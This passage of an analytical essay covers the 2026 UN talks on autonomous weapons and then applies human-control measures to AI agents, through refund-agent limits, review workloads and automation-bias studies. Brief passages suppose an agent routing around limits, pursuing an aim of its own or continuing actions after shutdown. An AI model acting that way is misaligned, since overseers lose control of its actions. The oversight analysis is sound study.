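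On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the paragraph. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. He added that a weapon's intended purpose and main function do not matter. Some delegations had proposed tests based on these criteria, but the group had not adopted them.

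A test of purpose would require evidence of what the designers intended, and most of that evidence would come from the manufacturer. The Harpy NG has a mode that keeps a human in charge, so its maker could say it was designed for that mode. Under a test of capability, that claim wouldn't matter, because the weapon can also find and attack targets by itself. A gun that an army bought to shoot down drones would likewise count as autonomous, whatever its main job.

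The chair also explained that, for the exception, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system selects which members of it to attack, the description covers the system. It would therefore cover a Harpy sent to look for radars, but not a missile fired at a convoy that an officer has located.

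A test of capability is broad enough to include a gun with an automatic mode even while its crew are aiming it by hand, and a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous weapon. This breadth causes little difficulty as long as the paragraph only describes weapons. But if a treaty banned everything that met the description, armies would have to give up equipment they normally use under close supervision, so any workable rule would also have to address how people use the weapon.

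The agreement is also tentative. In den Bosch called the paragraph a "working characterization," and Türkiye stated for the record that it was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. The chair's explanation was a comment on the text, although Colombia and Ireland want it to count in later work. The December draft allowed states to modify the description and exclude certain types of system later.

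Governments with positions as different as Russia's and Austria's agreed on a definition that does not depend on whether a machine has a mind. That probably helped, since nobody had to decide what a machine understands before deciding whether it was an autonomous weapon. But agreeing was also easy because no state had to give up a weapon to accept the definition. If a prohibition ever depends on paragraph 25, governments will read it much more suspiciously.

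### Which reasons stayed in

On Friday evening the group's chair, Mr. in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock," a diplomatic device that keeps the official date while talks run over. The report is dated 4 September, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. The machine transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what he thought the group had achieved and what many delegations regretted.

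Human control survived the negotiations. The chair described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, along with some measures for putting it into practice. The reason given for control is therefore legal, since the law requires certain judgements about an attack and places the duty to make them on people.

Governments could accept this while meaning very different things by it. Italy noted that humans may exercise control "directly or indirectly." Russia called human control an important part of complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Türkiye said the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The drafts had already dropped the word "meaningful," which annoyed campaigners. UNODA, the UN's disarmament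 office, lists one of their events during the session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The ICRC still called for "meaningful human control" in the headline of a statement on 18 November.

Accountability also survived, at least as a principle. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the final report, like the drafts, affirmed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This matches the repaired version of Sparrow's argument, which requires some human to answer for a death.

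But the group cut the reference to traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct what a weapon did and who authorised it. Mexico had wanted stronger provisions on both traceability and accountability, and France listed how to implement accountability in practice among the open questions. The December draft would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that he had reduced one paragraph, apparently the one on investigating incidents, to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters."

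This is a serious loss. In the Medicare case, people could work out what OpenAI's agent had done because the company still had records and reviewed them. If an army keeps no comparable record, a court may know that some human must answer for a strike but have no way to find out which one.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit was also removed, although the ICRC had urged states to keep it. Both the ICRC and Brazil regretted the removal. The chair pointed to a weaker requirement that remains, that people can understand how the weapons are used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. He had earlier softened this from a duty to ensure understanding, because understanding is difficult to guarantee. The 2026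 requirement concerns people's ability to understand the machine, whereas in 2011 the British had asked whether the machine could understand its commander.

Ethics was dropped entirely as an explicit reason. The December draft had asked for "due regard for ethical considerations" when humans assess an attack, and Ireland and Panama were among the states that regretted the deletion. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) refers to an earlier agreement that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work. Supporters of the dignity argument can still rely on the preamble of the CCW, which places civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience." An expert report cannot delete that wording, but the wording is so general that it has rarely decided anything by itself.

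Human Rights Watch also says that the final text refers only to IHL, where drafts had referred to international law as a whole. The chair's phrase, the law applicable in armed conflict, may leave a little more room. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons too. The narrower wording matters for Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about the freedom not to shoot, which relies on the human right to life.

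### Who cut the rest, and why

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States," for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The two accounts are consistent, but neither shows which government demanded which deletion.

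The states that objected had a legal argument. In den Bosch said on 3 September that some delegations did not think certain terms in the draft were agreed in IHL or had a shared meaning. The US delegate said his main concern was stating existing law accurately and clearly marking anything that was not law. This is reasonable for some of the deleted words. No treaty requires a weapon to be "explainable," and a state might fairly ask what the word would commit it to.

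It is less convincing for the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, already treats attacks with such weapons as indiscriminate. However, the United States has never ratified the treaty, and Türkiye, which is not a party either, stated that the report could not extend its obligations. Governments outside the treaty may see a new commitment in a sentence that the ICRC regards as a reminder of existing law.

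The chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons for a different reason. He explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. Using "should" instead would have risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations.

Almost all the language on predictability was deleted, even though that argument assumes nothing about what goes on inside a machine. The ethical language, which some supporters do base on what machines cannot grasp, was deleted too. The surviving wording was mostly language that governments could read as restating what they already accepted, while many of the deleted passages would have specified what engineers should build or what armies should record. An exception is that, according to Norway, the report still calls for steps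 to reduce bias, which affect how engineers design a system.

### Two more years

At the preparatory meeting, the ICRC's delegate argued against simply extending the expert group's mandate. The delegate said the mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the next step was to negotiate a treaty. In the early hours of 21 November, after a five-day Review Conference, the parties extended the group's mandate by two years.

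The new mandate goes further than the old one. The group had been formulating elements of an instrument, and it will now develop the instrument itself and recommend its legal nature. According to Anews, a binding protocol is one possibility. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop".

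Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed going further by launching negotiations on a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots reported a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts measure slightly different things, since a government can want negotiations without having decided that the result should be binding. Norway, for example, wanted a binding instrument to be one aim of the talks but also saw a use for practical guidelines.

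Russia opposed new binding rules. It told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. According to RTS, the United States also opposed a binding agreement but was keen to continue the talks. Its delegate proposed a mandate of several years with more meeting time, expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not forbid developing or using these weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports."

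Other military powers took positions in between. China supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted time for structured discussion. Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for less if other states were not.

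UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement," acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively, and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

### Consensus and the way around it

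The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority of the parties could want negotiations and not get them. The rule also shaped the September report. Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium all warned during the last two days that the text could not take further cuts, but a state that wanted an agreed report had little choice except to accept them.

States have bypassed the CCW before. When its talks produced only modest rules on landmines, a group of governments negotiated a ban elsewhere, and more than 120 states signed it in 1997. A similar process led to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons could begin the same way, and the General Assembly vote suggests that many states would sign it.

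The United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties. Singapore objected in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa wants negotiations but also opposes moving them, for fear of splitting the effort. The landmine ban discouraged some governments that refused to sign it, so a treaty among willing states might still achieve something. It would probably achieve less than the landmine ban, because anti-personnel mines were an old weapon that many armies could do without.

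### Checking a software setting

Another obstacle is that nobody has a reliable way to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles and take samples at a chemical plant, but an armed drone has the same camera, processor, radio and explosive charge whether it waits for an operator's approval or attacks by itself. The difference may be a setting that a technician can change in minutes once the inspectors have left.

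Watching the weapon in use doesn't settle the question either. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating troops the year before. The panel described the drone as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer has said that it cannot choose and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Both could be telling the truth about what they know, since a drone may have abilities that its users never switched on. Public information still does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack, according to Anews.

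Inspectors could learn more from the software, but armies guard it closely, partly because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognised targets could fool it. Türkiye stated that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Even with full access, inspectors would need to know that the army later installed the same program they had read.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution to these problems. An army would record each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and immediately deposit a short digital fingerprint of that record with an international body. If somebody later questioned a strike, the body could ask for the full record and compare it with the fingerprint, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the record. This could show that a person gave an order, but not whether the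 person had looked properly at the target first, and a government at war could stop keeping records.

Paragraph 25 describes weapons by what they can do. A limit on capability would be very difficult to police, because many drones could become capable of autonomous attack with new software. But it would be easier to show that a weapon fits the description, since nobody has to prove how an army was using it. A demonstration at an arms fair or a successful trial might be enough.

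The difficulty of verification is a reason to be cautious about a treaty, but it can't explain the whole failure. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned blinding laser weapons by consensus, in a protocol that doesn't provide for inspections. A laser that blinds soldiers may look much like one that measures distances, so cheating would not have been very hard. But few armies were counting on blinding lasers, and governments could give them up without losing much.

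Autonomous weapons offer armies major advantages. A drone that picks its own targets can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot, an advantage the Congressional Research Service mentions for operations where communications are poor. Such weapons can also react faster than people, and one operator can launch far more of them than anyone could steer. A government that expects its rivals to have these weapons will want very good evidence that they have given them up before it does the same, and at present nobody can supply that evidence. Military interest therefore makes the verification problem worse, and the consensus rule lets the governments with the strongest interest block an agreement.

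A country that wanted to restrict general AI agents within its own borders would find two of these obstacles easier to overcome. A parliament can pass a law by majority vote, and a regulator can order a company to keep logs, hand over its software and admit inspectors, under threat of a fine. No international body has such powers over an army. But companies would have strong reasons, much the same as those of armies, to want their agents free of limits, and they could point to foreign competitors not bound by the law.

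## What does human control consist of, and what would it require of a general agent?

A law requiring companies to keep their AI agents under human control would have to specify what the humans must do. Some answers from the weapons debate describe what a commander should know, others describe what a weapon should respond to, and the UN drafts list limits that people should set before the weapon is activated. The UN list is the easiest to apply to AI agents, although parts of it don't suit them well.

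### What the operator knows

Horowitz and Scharre studied how people use weapons today and what campaigners were asking for. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

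Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and processors, and leaves computers to guide the missile. They count this as meaningful control. Their standard therefore allows the pilot to rely on a display instead of seeing the target, provided the pilot has good reason to trust it. That trust depends on work that engineers and trainers did long before the flight.

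Horowitz and Scharre also describe a disagreement about what the requirement adds to existing law. Some people see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the laws of war. Others hold what Horowitz and Scharre call a maximalist view, that a weapon without meaningful human control would be illegal even if it satisfied every existing rule.

In war, the more modest view can rely on IHL, which already specifies what an attacker must check. Contract law and data protection law apply when an employee supervises an agent that answers customers' emails, but neither specifies what to check before each message goes out. A control requirement for agents would have to specify more of those checks itself.

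### Responding to human reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will according to which people control their actions if those actions come from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They turned this into two conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

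Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change, or when the facts that matter to those reasons change. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes under a child just as it does under an enemy, even though the soldier who buried it may have every reason not to kill a child. A Phalanx gun at sea does better because it fires at fast objects heading for the ship, which are what its crew want to hit.

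Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. For example, a driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace the crash back to the earlier decision to drink and drive.

Neither condition requires a human to approve what the system does, so a machine running on its own could satisfy both. Having a person approve every request would not satisfy either condition if that person didn't understand the requests.

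In tracking, "responding to reasons" describes how a system behaves and doesn't imply that it has a mind. Testers can check for it by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system acts differently. Purves and his co-authors asked for much more when they objected that a weapon cannot act for reasons of its own.

A general agent can track its user's reasons better than simpler software can, but the tracing condition is harder to meet. If a user tells an agent to cancel all of Friday's meetings, an agent built on a language model may notice that one of them is with an oncologist and ask before cancelling it. A simple script would cancel it with the rest. Tracing is harder because the user often doesn't know what the agent can do, and the developers don't know what the user will ask for.

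This account also leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to when, say, an employer and a customer want different things. It sets no threshold for how well the system must respond, so it would help a designer more than an inspector.

### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, start from the objections to autonomous weapons and ask what a human would have to do to answer them. They arrive at three roles, which correspond to the three grounds for human control:

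| Role of the human | Ground it answers |
|---|---|
| Prevent failures, so that a malfunction does not become an attack on civilians | Predictability |
| Bear accountability if the weapon breaks the law | Accountability |
| Exercise moral judgement in decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property | Dignity |

The case for having humans prevent failures and bear accountability doesn't depend on any claim about machine minds. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the remaining role of human control by contrasting a moral agent with an artificial one, which implies that a machine cannot be a moral agent. That claim is unnecessary if people owe each other a human decision regardless of what machines are like.

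The word "property" is harder to apply to agents. In war it covers a house in the path of a strike, but in an office it would require a human to decide every payment, including small refunds. A better rule for agents would require human judgement only for grave decisions about people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one formula can suit every weapon. They use a five-level scale of human control, adapted from the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column applies the scale to an agent that answers email.

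| Level | Weapon | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | The user writes and sends the reply |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | The agent drafts several replies and the user picks one |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve | The agent drafts one reply and the user must approve it |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can abort | The agent sends replies while the user watches and can stop it |
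| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The agent sends replies until it has finished |

Their default is L1 or L2, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. L3 may be enough if humans have already located the target, or if the weapon is used in a desert or on the high seas where there are no civilians. L4 may be enough for a gun that defends a ship or a base. They regard L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control. Weapon features including loitering, swarming and learned decision-making always count in favour of more control.

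An agent built on a language model always makes learned decisions, so this scheme would push every such agent towards the top of the table, where it is little more than a writing aid. That default suits these agents poorly, but setting different levels for different uses would still work well. A firm could allow L5 for reading public web pages and L4 for sorting files, but require L3 for paying a new supplier.

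Amoroso and Tamburrini also criticise the view, which the Dutch government once advocated, that commanders exercise control when they plan a mission. They accept that this may work when the target's position is known. But if a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, the planners cannot know what it will find, and civilians may arrive after the planning is done. The criticism applies even more strongly to a general agent, which works out nearly all of its steps as it goes. The usual defence of such an agent is that most of its steps can do little harm.

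Human involvement must also be of good quality, which according to Amoroso and Tamburrini requires training and a machine whose proposals can be explained. Operators need information they can understand and the reasons for what the machine proposes. Many machine-learning systems cannot provide those reasons, and Amoroso and Tamburrini consider weapons with this limitation incompatible with proper control.

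Applied strictly, that requirement would also rule out most general agents. It would still help a lot to require only that the person approving an action be told what it will do. Someone approving a line of code needs to know that it will delete last year's invoices, but not how the model came to write it. The description should preferably come from separate software, because an agent that has misunderstood the code will also describe it wrongly.

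### The American formula

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which comes from Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012, a few months before Article 36 published its paper. According to the department's summary, the directive also requires that people use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and that the weapons prove reliable under realistic conditions.

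An officer who sends a Harpy to look for radars in a certain valley exercises judgement in deciding to launch it, but has no control over it afterwards. An essay in War on the Rocks uses this distinction between judgement and control to defend the American wording. It argues that talk of humans "in the loop" implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and that the important judgement is the one a person makes before deploying the weapon. The comparison with conventional weapons is weaker for a loitering weapon like the Harpy, because the officer's judgement at launch has to cover everything it might find over several hours.

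The word "appropriate" sets no minimum. The United States holds that no fixed level of judgement suits every context, and Amoroso and Tamburrini agree. But they want states to write down the right level for each context, while the directive leaves most of this to the Department.

A more concrete provision of the directive is that a weapon should complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and should otherwise stop or ask an operator before continuing. This rule is easy to apply to an agent, which should stop and ask for more access if it cannot finish a task with the access its user gave it.

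The directive may be about to change. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and the Department may have finished a revision without publicising it.

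The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A Senate committee finished marking up the bill in June 2026. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could no longer drop the human-judgment requirement simply by rewriting its own directive.

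The formula can allow a great deal of autonomy. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. He added that humans must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered," according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A machine could meet this demand for predictability without anyone approving its targets.

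### The uses of a vague phrase

Horowitz and Scharre warned that "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" if nobody defined it, and that writing an undefined term into international agreements might lead to bad policy. China made a similar complaint in 2018, calling the concept rather general and asking for more detail.

The usual reply is that this "constructive ambiguity," as Amoroso and Tamburrini call it, kept governments talking. They could discuss what humans ought to do without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. By 2018, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had accepted that humans should stay involved to some extent, although not all of them liked the phrase "meaningful human control."

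There was little agreement beyond that, and even the order of the words has caused difficulty. Late in the 2026 talks, the draft's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement," where "human" no longer clearly applies to "control." According to a United Nations machine transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could support the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

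A law on agents could use "meaningful human control" to state its aim, but it would need much more specific rules to achieve it. Diplomats can accept a vague phrase because they can postpone deciding what it requires, while an inspector visiting a company has to say whether its payment agent complies.

### The measures in the UN draft

The GGE on LAWS came closest to such rules in its draft of December 2025. It said that states should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control through measures that include the following:

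- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
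- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

States had agreed to this wording only provisionally. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair had just moved the idea of human judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep the level of detail in the later version of these measures. The final report kept some measures of this kind, though the details may differ from the December list.

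The measures limit the weapon in advance, but none requires a person to approve an attack. Within those limits, the weapon may select and attack targets by itself. It could therefore operate at L5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid.

Even the original Harpy might satisfy much of the list. Its operators choose the area, it attacks only radars, and it can attack only once. Nobody can stop it after launch, but the draft lists timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a Harpy that destroyed itself when it found no target would comply.

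### The same measures for an office agent

Suppose a small online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads and sends email, runs code on the shop's server and makes payments from the shop's bank account. The limits in the right-hand column are invented, but existing software could enforce most of them.

| Measure | Weapon | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | It may attack only radars | It may write only to existing customers and pay only the card used for the purchase |
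| Duration | It may search until noon | Its access to email and payments expires at 6 p.m. |
| Area | It must stay within one valley | It can reach only listed folders, accounts and servers |
| Number of engagements | It may attack twice | It may send 50 emails and pay out £1,000 a day |
| No significant change of mission | It cannot add tanks to its list of targets | It cannot raise its own limits or take on a new task because an email tells it to |
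| Timely deactivation | An operator can call it off, or it disarms itself | Staff can stop it, cancel queued payments and revoke its passwords |
| Chain of command | An officer assesses whether the attack is lawful | A named manager sets the limits and answers for them |

A firm can write these limits into the agent's instructions or build them into the systems that the agent uses. The second method is much safer. If the shop tells its agent never to spend more than £1,000, the limit depends on the agent following the instruction. If the bank rejects any payment over the limit, it doesn't matter whether the agent misread the instruction, forgot it or had some aim of its own. (An agent may still find a way around a limit that its user thought was secure.)

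### Four hundred actions an hour

Many people would ask for a human to approve everything an agent does. Suppose, as a plausible example, that an agent takes 400 actions an hour, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message, and that a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing one hour of the agent's actions would then take that person 3 hours and 20 minutes.

| What the person reviews | Actions reviewed per hour | Human time per hour of agent work |
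|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 200 minutes |
| The 5% that are hard to reverse | 20 | 10 minutes |

Reviewing all 400 actions an hour would keep more than three people busy without a break. If the firm assigned only one person, they would have nine seconds for each action. Review would also slow the agent down. If each action took nine seconds plus a 30-second wait for an answer, the agent would manage only about 92 an hour. If it waited for an answer on only one action in twenty, it would manage about 343.

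The ten-minute total assumes that 30 seconds is enough for each review, but hard-to-reverse actions deserve a careful look. If each review took three minutes, the same 20 would fill the whole hour. Reviewing selectively still saves a lot of time, but a firm that uses all of that time to run more agents will soon have as much reviewing to do as before.

Somebody also has to decide which actions belong to the 5%. If the sorting misses two of the 20 each hour, 16 hard-to-reverse actions will go ahead without review over an eight-hour day. If the agent does the sorting, the safeguard will depend on the judgement it is supposed to check. A fixed rule, such as sending every payment above £100 and every permanent deletion to a person, is cruder but easier to inspect.

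Every action that needs approval takes human time, whereas a limit takes time mainly when somebody sets or changes it. The £1,000 cap works as well at 4,000 actions an hour as at 400, and it still works when the supervisor is tired. The value of an approval depends on how well the supervisor notices mistakes, which experiments have measured.

Limits have a weakness too, because they permit any action that stays within them. The agent could refund £1,000 a day to people who returned nothing without exceeding any cap. A sensible rule would therefore use limits for everything and also require approval for the few actions that could do serious damage within those limits. Under the dignity argument, a human must make grave decisions about a person, such as whether to dismiss them, and a limit on the number of dismissals could not substitute for that.

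### Which measures translate badly

Limits on duration are the easiest to apply to AI agents, because a password that expires at a set time limits how long an agent can act, just as a fuel tank limits how long a weapon can operate. The other measures are harder to apply, to varying degrees.

Counting engagements makes sense for weapons because each one is a strike, and strikes are broadly comparable. An agent's actions vary much more in the harm they can do. Fifty polite emails may do no harm, while one with the customer database attached could ruin a business. An agent that writes code can also make ten thousand deletions with a single command. Limits on money spent, data leaving the business and records changed would be more useful than a count of actions. They should apply to the user's whole account, because otherwise ten agents on it could each spend the full amount.

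Geographic limits on weapons carry over only partly to AI agents. A firm can enforce a list of permitted servers, which resembles a perimeter. But a weapon's effects mostly stay near the place it hits, while an email sent from a permitted server can reach anyone in the world. An agent confined to one mailbox can still persuade a customer in another country to do something foolish.

The restriction to military objects has no good counterpart for general agents. International humanitarian law defines what armies may attack, but no body of law defines whom an agent may email. The firm has to draw up its own list, which will be easy for an agent that handles refunds and almost impossible for one that has to find new customers.

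An agent is harder to deactivate than a drone. Shutting down a drone ends its attack, but after an agent shuts down, the payments it scheduled may still go out and a program it started on another server may keep running. Stopping an agent while it is moving a database could also leave half the records in each place. A useful off switch has to cancel what the agent has started and leave the firm's systems usable, so engineers need to plan and test it in advance.

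The rule against significant changes of mission is the hardest to apply to general agents. A weapon's mission is a set of parameters that engineers can lock. An agent's mission may be a sentence such as "sort out our late refunds." Users want the agent to revise its plan when the first attempt fails, so a rule that forbade every change of plan would make agents much less useful.

The rule could instead lock the agent's permissions and leave it free to choose among permitted steps. The agent then couldn't give itself access to the payroll, but it could still decide that the quickest way to clear the backlog is to reject every claim, which requires only permission to send email. Whether that counts as a significant change depends on what the shop's owner meant by "sort out," which she may never have thought about.

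## Does required human supervision work in practice?

Requiring a person to approve a machine's actions does little good if the person doesn't notice the machine's mistakes. Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons for about half a century, and researchers have tested how well people check a machine's advice in experiments, hiring and programming. People catch far fewer mistakes than such rules depend on, though often because they don't get what they need to catch them.

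### The Patriot accidents

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them and recommends which ones to fire at. In March, a battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, describe the Patriot as nearly autonomous, with only the launch decision left to a human. The crew made that decision without the information they needed to question the computer's output.

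The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary adds that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training covered how to recognise generic threats but included little on how to spot a false alarm. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

In April another battery shot down a US Navy fighter. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready while the system was in an automatic mode, and it fired without anyone ordering it to. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents to a mix of machine and human errors, made worse by an established habit of relying on the automatic settings.

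### How practice lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), studied the Patriot accidents and three cases in which air defences shot down airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They found that automation left the operators with less to do but made their remaining job harder, according to Bode's summary in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025). Operators sit and watch for long periods, then suddenly have to judge a system they only partly understand, often within a couple of seconds.

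Bode argues that automating air defence has changed what armed forces regard as adequate control. Since the 1960s they have handed more and more tasks to air defence systems because incoming missiles were too fast for people. Each new system made a few seconds of supervision seem more normal, though nobody had decided on principle that this was enough. Diplomats who now ask for human control may therefore get a promise to continue what crews already do.

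Five disasters can show how supervision fails but not how often, and the study has no comparison sample of cases where a crew correctly held fire. The claim about standards is also hard to test, because armies may accept minimal supervision of a gun that shoots at missiles over the sea and still reject it for a weapon that targets people. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want strict control over most weapons, make this kind of exception for defensive guns.

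The 1988 *Vincennes* case also supports the opposite worry, that human supervisors may trust an automated system too little. The crew might have held fire if they had trusted their ship's system more.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to a machine by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then saw ten partly or fully obscured planes and had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each.

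After most answers, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer 20% of the time after receiving the AI's recommendation. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this. People who had done badly in practice also changed their answers more often.

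The AI adviser was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The figures therefore measure how easily the AI swayed people, and only indirectly measure automation bias. The participants were also members of the public who had nothing at stake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original experiment who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians. They deferred nearly twice as often to an adviser described as thoroughly tested as to one described as still in testing, while the civilians deferred to both almost equally often.

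This is encouraging, and the researchers suggest that military education may explain it. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice planes right, against 52% for the civilians, who could have scored about 50% by guessing. Civilians who were guessing had good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An army that improves its software may therefore end up with worse supervisors, because they rarely see the software fail.

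### Lavender

Lavender is a program the Israeli army used in Gaza to recommend people as possible targets. It does not carry out attacks, and a human has to approve each strike, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Lavender program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He based the report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers' superiors had reportedly approved this use of the program knowing it was wrong in about 10% of cases.

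The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, also call the claim that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect." They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders required in a target. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records.

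If the officer's account is right, one person could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. About 100 of them would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would catch only the errors where the target was a woman. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision was setting the required level of confidence, which a commander could do once for thousands of people. On either account, the army could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

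### Supervising decisions about citizens

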